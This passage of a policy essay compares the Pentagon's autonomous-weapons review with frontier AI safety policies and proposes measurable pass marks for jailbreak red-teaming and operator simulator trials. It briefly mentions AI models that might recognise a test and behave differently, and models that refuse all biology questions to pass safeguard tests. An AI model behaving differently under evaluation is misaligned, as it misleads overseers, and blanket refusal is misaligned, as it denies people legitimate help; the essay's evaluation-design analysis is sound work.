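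The better choice therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. As an invented example, suppose the Pentagon could buy a $20 million study of how much human judgment a loitering munition needs, and that without it each new munition costs an extra $2 million in analysis and argument. The study pays for itself after ten munitions. If new technology makes it obsolete after three, the department has spent $20 million to save $6 million. No weapon went through the full senior review in the first decade of Directive 3000.09, so a study written only for those reviews would have been a poor investment.

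However, engineers on many programs have to interpret the phrase as well as senior officials, because the requirement for human judgment also covers weapons that are exempt from senior review. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. A designer who can't find out may build too little human judgment into a weapon, or abandon a good design because it might not meet the requirement.

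Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle the law's content from how detailed it should be. A rule can be very detailed, with one limit for a ship's gun and another for a drone near a town, for instance. The US government explains that the appropriate level of judgment depends on context. This is a good argument against a single limit, but not necessarily against setting limits in advance. It supports waiting only if there are too many contexts to study beforehand, or if most of them may never arise.

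### The argument for frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

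Anthropic's experience supports much of this. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped that approach in October 2024 because, according to its change log, such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company had also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

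The threshold for AI-accelerated research was hard to write too. Anthropic introduced its present form in February 2026 and revised it in April and July. One problem was that the earlier wording did not settle whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up progress while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July, Anthropic decided that it would not. A legislature that had written the February wording into law might have needed years to correct it.

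But alongside principles, Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how developers comply and to build expertise urgently. They expect the requirements to become more specific over time. Anthropic similarly hopes that its recommendations to the industry will become "increasingly specific". If no regulator can do this work, the difficulty of writing good rules is a reason to expect standards to stay vague.

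### How Britain made a vague duty more precise

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts and a regulator have spelled out a good deal of what this requires, even though the wording sounds as open as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The courts began interpreting the phrase before the act existed, because older mining law used similar words. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found a mine's owner liable for the death of a miner when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, not just somewhat greater.

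Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, the House of Lords excused the owner of a gypsum mine. A rare and hidden fault had brought down the roof, and props would have given only uncertain protection. Other mine owners could read both judgments and compare their own roofs with those in the two cases.

The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, later added numbers. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most that workers should face, apart from exceptional groups, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public. It considered a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for workers and the public alike. Between these limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator also valued preventing a death at about £1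 million.

A hypothetical factory shows how far this narrows the argument. A machine there exposes each of 100 workers to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year for 20 years, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2. A change that removes nine-tenths of the risk would prevent 0.18 deaths, worth £180,000 at the regulator's figure. If the change is a £50,000 guard, the employer clearly has to fit it. If it is a new £5 million building, at almost 28 times the benefit, the employer probably doesn't have to build it. A £300,000 change could still lead to a dispute, because the regulator has set no single ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

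The numbers are guidelines rather than law, and applying the phrase still requires judgment. But an engineer can now often predict the answer, and inspectors who disagree can identify which figure they disagree about.

Several conditions made this possible. The judges and inspectors did not own the mines and factories. Courts published their reasons, so a decision about one roof could guide the owner of another. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats precedent as part of the choice between rules and standards, since a published decision can turn part of a standard into a rule. There were many cases, and because employers must report deaths and serious injuries, the regulator could see where precautions were failing.

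The 1974 act also makes an accused employer prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer usually knows much better than an inspector what a precaution would cost. If the inspector had to prove that more was reasonably practicable, an employer could benefit from exaggerating the cost or keeping quiet about a cheap alternative.

But the process was slow. The regulator published its 2001 guidance 52 years after the *Edwards* judgment, and many of the cases that helped clarify the duty arose from someone's death.

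### Who decides about a weapon

The three officials who approve an autonomous weapon have some independence from the people who want to build it. They hold different posts, and any one of them can block approval. But all three work for the Department of Defense, which will use the weapon. The department also limits the working group that supports them to federal employees and active-duty service members. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a representative in the group but no vote on approval.

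The directive doesn't require the department to publish its decisions. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly when a munition stops and waits for an operator could use that knowledge against it. But the department could build up precedents without publishing them. If one panel wrote down why it accepted a munition that can fly for half an hour without radio contact, the next panel could read that explanation before reviewing a munition that can fly for an hour.

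The directive does seem to depend on some record of what officials approved. A modified weapon needs a new review if it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved", and commanders must use a weapon in a way consistent with its approval. Neither rule can work without such a record, but the record might cover only targets, places and missions, and not explain why the level of human judgment was enough. Without that explanation, each new group of officials may have to work that out again, and the under secretaries are political appointees who often leave when the administration changes.

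The arrangements for learning from failures are better. The department must collect data from a weapon after operational testing, as directed by the test office, and monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings require more tests. If the loitering munition attacked the wrong vehicle 2 percent of the time in tests but 5 percent of the time in combat, engineers should find out. But the three officials might not reconsider their approval, because the directive requires a new review when a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one, but not when an unchanged weapon performs worse than expected.

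The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define an urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review once the need has passed.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the points that officials must verify. The directive's other requirements still apply. A program must test the weapon, lawyers must review it, and the weapon must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, although the senior officials don't have to verify that it does.

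There is a good reason to have a waiver. If soldiers are dying because they lack a defense against a new enemy drone, a review that takes months could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But a weapon fielded under a waiver is likely to be new and little tested, so the department could learn a lot from its first months of use. A waiver that expired after six months unless the three officials reviewed the results would keep most of the speed and still add a case to the record.

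### Who decides about a model

An AI company's own executives decide whether its safeguards are good enough, so the decision-maker is less independent than in a weapons review. But Anthropic publishes far more of its reasoning than the Pentagon does, and it must explain its conclusions again in a new Risk Report every three to six months.

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had three additional powers. It can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and it must receive regular briefings. Anthropic bars reviewing organizations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with close personal relationships with its staff.

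These powers matter only if the trust uses them. As of mid-August, the trust had not asked for an outside review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR did review two sections of the August report, but under other arrangements.

An outside review can also arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the trust. Formal reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing these reviews before the board and the trust examine a report, but has not committed to doing so. METR's reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal version of the report,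 and they expected the terms of future reviews to differ.

Redactions make the published reasons less useful as precedents. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, but its list of permitted reasons includes trade secrets, and it describes the list as incomplete. A report can also be hard to check because it relies on evidence that is not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied substantially on such evidence in the February report, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR needed answers to more than two dozen questions.

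Anthropic has committed to sharing the full text of each report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether the company has followed its main procedures. The firm can confirm whether a report appeared on time, but its review does not cover whether the safeguards were good enough.

Other outside checks are still voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

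The best evidence that Anthropic can learn from failures comes from the eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without searching the raw transcripts.

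Anthropic used another model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" in February to "low".

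That is much more than outsiders have learned about any weapons review, and other developers can now look for the same gap. But the correction did not make the standard more precise. Anthropic's policy does not link "very low" or "low" to any particular safeguards, so readers still can't tell how large a gap would have made the risk unacceptable. A British court hearing a case about a similar failure would have had to decide whether the company should have done more, and its decision would have guided other companies.

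### When competitors are less careful

Some of the obligations in Anthropic's policy also depend on other companies, and Williams and Freund trace how these clauses have changed. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

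The current policy works the other way round. Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises more in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if necessary while it has a significant lead | How advanced competitors' unreleased models are |
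| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments for safety | Safeguards that reduce risk at least as much as theirs, with delays if necessary | How good every competitor's safeguards are |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

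The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when somebody most needs to slow down. Anthropic could still choose to pause then, but the policy does not require it to.

Anthropic's reasoning is more than an excuse, because different companies' AI models put the same public at risk and an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. By contrast, a factory owner in Britain cannot defend an unguarded machine by showing that the factory next door has one too, because the neighbor's machine does not endanger the owner's workers.

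However, Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in. The first two rows require "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and much of that evidence is likely to be secret. If the company is unsure, it uses its own judgment. A company that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to find the evidence insufficient.

The policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, and justifies continuing partly by comparison with competitors, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The Pentagon has no similar duty to explain a waiver to the public, but an official who requests one needs the Deputy Secretary's approval. Anthropic's board and the trust must likewise approve the Risk Report if the comparison plays a major role in the decision to continue.

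### Where the comparison breaks

A weapon under review has a stated mission. Reviewers know which targets it should attack and roughly where, so they can ask whether the level of human judgment is appropriate for that mission. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. This makes a safeguard standard harder to write but not impossible, because developers can still specify the few uses they most want to prevent.

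Other law also applies to weapons covered by the directive. Legal reviews must address the law of war, and commanders must follow that law when they use the weapon. If a commander knowingly sends the loitering munition to attack civilians, the attack is illegal however the senior officials interpreted "appropriate". The law of war also has open standards, such as the ban on attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, but these do not depend on what the three officials decide. Less outside law constrains a model, because American laws on frontier AI largely leave the company to write its own safeguard standard. A vague phrase in a company's framework can therefore do more damage than an equally vague phrase in the directive.

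The decision-makers have different incentives too. The Pentagon does not earn money by approving a weapon, although its officials may feel pressure to field it before an adversary has a similar one. An AI company earns revenue from releasing a model and may lose customers if it delays. An independent decision-maker is therefore more important for model releases, but the weapons review comes closer to having one.

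The British method is also hardest to copy where the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Courts and inspectors learned what was reasonably practicable from a long series of accidents, most of which killed few people. A mistaken strike by one munition is similarly limited in scale, and investigators can study it afterward. But AI companies and regulators cannot responsibly wait for several engineered epidemics to learn what counts as a "strong argument", so they will have to learn mainly from tests and near misses. They can learn from one another's near misses only if the companies disclose them.

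## What would a testable standard look like?

A testable standard for AI safeguards could require 59 skilled testers to spend up to 100 hours each trying to get dangerous help from a model. The safeguards would be rejected if any tester succeeded. A standard for human judgment could require a simulator test in which 61 trained operators each see one wrong attack among many correct ones. The weapon would be rejected if more than two operators failed to stop the wrong attack. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind them shows what a company or the Pentagon would have to decide before testing.

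### From tolerated harm to hours of effort

The AI example simplifies a method from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has reported that some AI developers have begun to explore safety cases.

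*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retesting, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The company frameworks are weakest on what the safeguards must achieve and how to decide whether they do. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, connect these two steps by working from a tolerated level of harm to a test result.

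| Quantity | Invented value | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the model may add | 1 expected death a year | The company or a regulator |
| Serious attempts by novices to make a certain weapon | 10 a year | Experts on the threat |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 100 | Experts on the threat |
| Increase in the chance of success with an unguarded model | 1 percentage point | Experts, using capability tests |
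| Share of these novices who would spend over 100 hours evading safeguards | 5 percent | Experts on the threat |

Without safeguards, the model would add 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year, so the safeguards must remove nine-tenths of the added risk. If everyone willing to spend more than 100 hours gets the model's full help, and these people are otherwise typical, they account for 5 percent of the original added risk. The others account for less than another 5 percent if each has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through. The safeguards therefore meet the limit if an attacker has less than a 5 percent chance of defeating them within 100 hours.

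Clymer and colleagues use curves instead of a single cutoff at 100 hours. They estimate how a novice's chance of success rises with the time invested, and how much time different novices would invest. Safeguards make each attempt take longer, so more people give up before they succeed. The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage per success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk the model adds.

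To measure the extra time, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. The company scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers can work on the requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. Banning their accounts would interrupt the test, so the company instead adds the time that a separate team needs to get around a ban.

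The result depends on several claims that a critic could challenge separately. Three of these claims are that the testers are at least as capable as the novices they represent, that the safeguards in the test match those in the product, and that the safeguards will stay switched on. The third claim would have been false for the contractors who used Anthropic's models without working classifiers for eleven months.

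The method also requires testers to keep searching for weaknesses after release, and the company must correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month deadline was short enough. A month would be too long for an attack that someone could complete in a few days.

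If the next model adds 2 percentage points instead of 1, the safeguards must remove 95 percent of the added risk. The 100-hour test would no longer be enough, because the most persistent 5 percent would use up the whole allowance. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers specify how their requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, which Anthropic's promise to match its first classifiers does not do.

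### How many trials are enough?

The simplest test uses independent trials, each of which the safeguards either pass or fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the answer is 299 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure, and 29,956 for a rate of 0.01 percent. Permitting one failure makes the test longer:

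| Failure rate to rule out | Trials if no failure is permitted | Trials if one failure is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The longer test is often worth the extra trials because it is less likely to reject good safeguards by chance. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, but only an 8 percent chance of two or more in 473. Under both tests, safeguards that fail 1 percent of the time have about a 5 percent chance of passing.

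The 95 percent figure is only a convention. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Testing must then raise the odds that the model is safe from even to 100 to 1. If an unsafe model would fail 1 percent of trials and a safe model 0.5 percent, that takes 915 trials without a failure.

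### Attackers who adapt

These calculations are valid only if the trials are independent. Test prompts often come from a few templates, and a safeguard that handles one prompt well will probably handle similar ones well too. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests a screening system for genome designs, gives an extreme example. The system refused none of 288 harmless plans. If the plans were independent, this would show with 95 percent confidence that the true refusal rate for harmless plans is below about 1 percent. But nearly all the plans came from three templates, and three independent trials would show only that the rate is below 63 percent, at the same confidence level.

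Attackers make the problem worse because they learn. Someone who fails 50 times may use what they learned to succeed on the next attempt, and can then keep using the same jailbreak. A thousand failed attempts by one tester are therefore weak evidence about the next thousand. Kaur counts a whole campaign by an adaptive tester as a single trial, however many prompts it includes. A second trial needs a different tester who knows nothing about the first tester's work.

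Testers can still measure how much effort an attack campaign takes. The AI Security Institute timed how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. By December 2025, the institute had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested. FAR.AI, a research organization, measured cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models broke for under $300, while the other two withstood the attacks.

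Success rates per attempt are easier to compare but measure something narrower. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The figures suggest that Astra's safeguards are stronger, but they do not show how long a determined attacker would need to break either set.

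For the invented model, the unit should therefore be a campaign. Ruling out a 5 percent chance of success takes 59 campaigns without a success, which gives this criterion:

*59 skilled testers, working separately, each spend up to 100 hours on the safeguards as customers will encounter them. The safeguards pass if no tester obtains useful answers to one-tenth of the requests.*

The one-tenth figure is also invented, on the assumption that fewer answers would give an attacker little help. The test would take up to 5,900 hours, about four times as long as testers spent on one layer of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards. Both systems in the AI Security Institute's comparison would have failed. But the institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, so 100 hours of expert work is a stricter test than the calculation requires.

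The testers' skill must also be checked, because 59 poor testers would find nothing either. Kaur recommends trying the testers on a reference model known to have the weakness. If testers beat bad safeguards 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the safeguards are bad by a factor of nine. If they instead beat acceptable safeguards 85 percent of the time, an unsuccessful campaign cuts those odds by only a third. The company could declare the test invalid unless at least nine-tenths of its testers beat a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards.

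### A simulator trial for human judgment

The Pentagon's operational test manual already lists users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time as something to test, but it sets no pass mark. A simulator trial could add one for the loitering munition that the two reviewers disagreed about.

In earlier tests, the munition attacked the wrong kind of vehicle 20 times in 1,000. Suppose the army will tolerate 2 wrong attacks in 1,000. By the same calculation as for the missile launcher's interlocks, operators must then stop nine out of ten wrong attacks. The time they have to do so depends on the weapon. It runs from when the munition commits to a target until a stop command no longer works, which might be 12 seconds.

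The army picks 61 operators at random from the units that will use the munition. Each works a four-hour watch in the simulator and supervises 50 attacks, one of which is wrong. They know that errors are possible, but not when one will occur or how many there will be. The criterion could read:

*No more than 2 of the 61 operators fail to stop the wrong attack within 12 seconds, and the operators as a group call off no more than 5 percent of the correct attacks.*

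Two misses in 61 give 95 percent confidence that operators miss fewer than 10 percent of wrong attacks. Each operator faces only one wrong attack because several misses by the same careless operator would not be independent. In the earlier exercises, crews called off 17 of 20 attacks after civilian trucks arrived, but such a small test cannot rule out that crews miss a third of these cases.

The trial also clarifies the argument about jamming. If the enemy jams the radio link in a fifth of attacks, and the munition makes 20 wrong attacks per 1,000 when jammed and 2 per 1,000 otherwise, the average is 5.6 per 1,000. That exceeds the army's limit even if every operator performs as required. The program could make the munition stop attacking when it loses contact, reduce the munition's error rate, or ask the army to justify a higher limit.

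The US government's explanation of human judgment also covers decisions before launch. A similar trial could give commanders planning files, a few of which contain old reconnaissance or a road with civilian traffic that the planners overlooked, and count how many bad launches they approve. This would be harder to score, because experts would first have to agree on which launches are bad.

### What the simulator captures and misses

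Research on people who supervise machines suggests that small changes to the trial could greatly affect the result. In vigilance experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. A ten-minute exercise would therefore overstate how well the operators perform over longer periods.

In a 1993 study of automation and complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform several flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. The trial should therefore give operators their usual radio calls and paperwork, and a long run of correct attacks before the wrong one.

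The proportion of wrong attacks in the trial also matters. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A trial in which half the attacks were wrong could therefore pass operators who would do badly in the field. One wrong attack in 50 matches the munition's measured error rate, but if engineers improve the munition, operators could become more likely to miss its remaining errors.

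Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) adds that people lose the skills they need to take over from a machine if they rarely use them. The army should therefore test operators in the week they finish their course and again several months later.

Even in a realistic simulator, operators know that nobody will die, and they may be more alert because they expect a trick. The trial does not measure whether a frightened or exhausted operator would overrule the weapon, or whether a junior operator would call off an attack that a superior wanted. It includes only errors that its designers thought of, while an enemy will try to cause new ones.

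The trial also tests only part of what "judgment" means. An operator could stop every attack on a wrong vehicle without considering whether an attack on the right vehicle was worth the danger to people nearby. Passing the trial should therefore be necessary but not sufficient for approval.

### Objections to measurable criteria

People whose project depends on reaching a number will look for easy ways to reach it. A model that refuses every question about biology would pass the red-team test, and an operator who stops every attack would never let a wrong one through. The usual remedy is to measure both kinds of error, which is why the simulator criterion limits how many correct attacks operators may call off. For models, GovAI wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models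 on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

A company could also game the test in other ways. It could choose testers who have little reason to succeed. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues propose paying large rewards for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. A company could also train its model on the test questions, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Finally, it could repeat a failed test until it passes. If bad safeguards have a 5 percent chance of passing one test, they have about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, so the company must report every test it starts.

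These remedies are imperfect, especially if a model can recognize a test and behave differently. But an open-ended standard is easier to game, because a company can call its safeguards "robust" without manipulating any test.

Rare harms are a more serious difficulty. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 independent trials, and nobody can run even one realistic trial of an epidemic. Both criteria avoid this problem by testing an earlier step, such as how long an attacker needs or how often an operator notices an error, but experts must then estimate how that step relates to the final harm. When a harm is too rare for testing to rule out, Kaur wants developers to say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

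Those expert estimates can create false confidence. If there are 30 serious attempts a year instead of 10, the unguarded model adds 30 expected deaths, and the most persistent 5 percent of attackers account for 1.5 of them. The safeguards could then pass the 59-person test while expected deaths still exceed the limit of 1. More red-teaming would not reveal the error, because it is in the estimated number of attempts.

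Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right as long as decision-makers can see the inputs. A critic who believes there are 30 attempts a year can then redo the calculation and explain why the company should have required more, which isn't possible when the standard is only to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

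Publishing a threshold might also help an adversary. An enemy who knew that operators needed 12 seconds could try to leave them less time. If a company published detailed test questions, readers might learn which steps in making a weapon matter most. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers' methods for testing biological risk were often very opaque. It suggested that the danger of spreading hazardous information might explain some of this opacity, but probably not all of it.

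Developers can usually publish the pass mark and the result without revealing the questions or the successful attacks. A result such as "None of 59 testers succeeded within 100 hours" would be little help to an attacker. If the safeguards fail, the company can repair them before it publishes the details. According to techUK (2024), Britain's institute planned a similar compromise for its own tests: it would keep its methods confidential but release selected results. For a weapon, even the pass mark may have to stay classified, but the senior officials and the congressional defense committees could still see it.

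### Ranges, written reasons and criteria fixed in advance

A range can represent uncertainty better than a single number. If experts think there are between 3 and 30 serious attempts a year, the company could repeat the calculation for both values. It could then require the safeguards to pass at 30, or approve them at 10 and explain why it considers 30 unlikely. Always using the worst value could make evaluations overly cautious, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

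The test can also allow for a result between pass and fail. Even if the average tester had only a 1 percent chance of defeating the safeguards, the safeguards would fail the 59-person test about 45 percent of the time. The plan could therefore add 34 testers if exactly one of the first 59 succeeds, and pass the safeguards if none of the additional testers defeats them. This would make good safeguards less likely to fail, but it would also raise the chance of passing safeguards that 5 percent of testers can defeat, from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent. The company should accept that higher risk before it knows whether it will need the extra testers.

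Some results need written reasons as well as a count, because some jailbreaks are much more serious than others. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much capability they provide, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Reviewers could use such a scale to explain why they accepted one weakness and rejected another, and later reviewers could check whether those decisions were consistent.

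Companies could make a modest start by reporting the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave both. Kaur also wants developers to register the harms they will test for, the failure rates they aim to detect and their decision rules before they decide on a release. The EU Code already asks companies to define measurable criteria in advance. Filing the full test plan with an outside body would let others confirm that the company had not changed it after seeing the results.

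This step would fit easily into the weapons directive, because senior officials review each weapon twice. At the review before formal development, they could approve the simulator trial and its pass mark, before anyone knows how the operators will perform. At the review before fielding, they would compare the results with that mark. They could still approve a munition that failed, but they would have to explain in writing why three or four misses were acceptable when they had agreed on a maximum of two.
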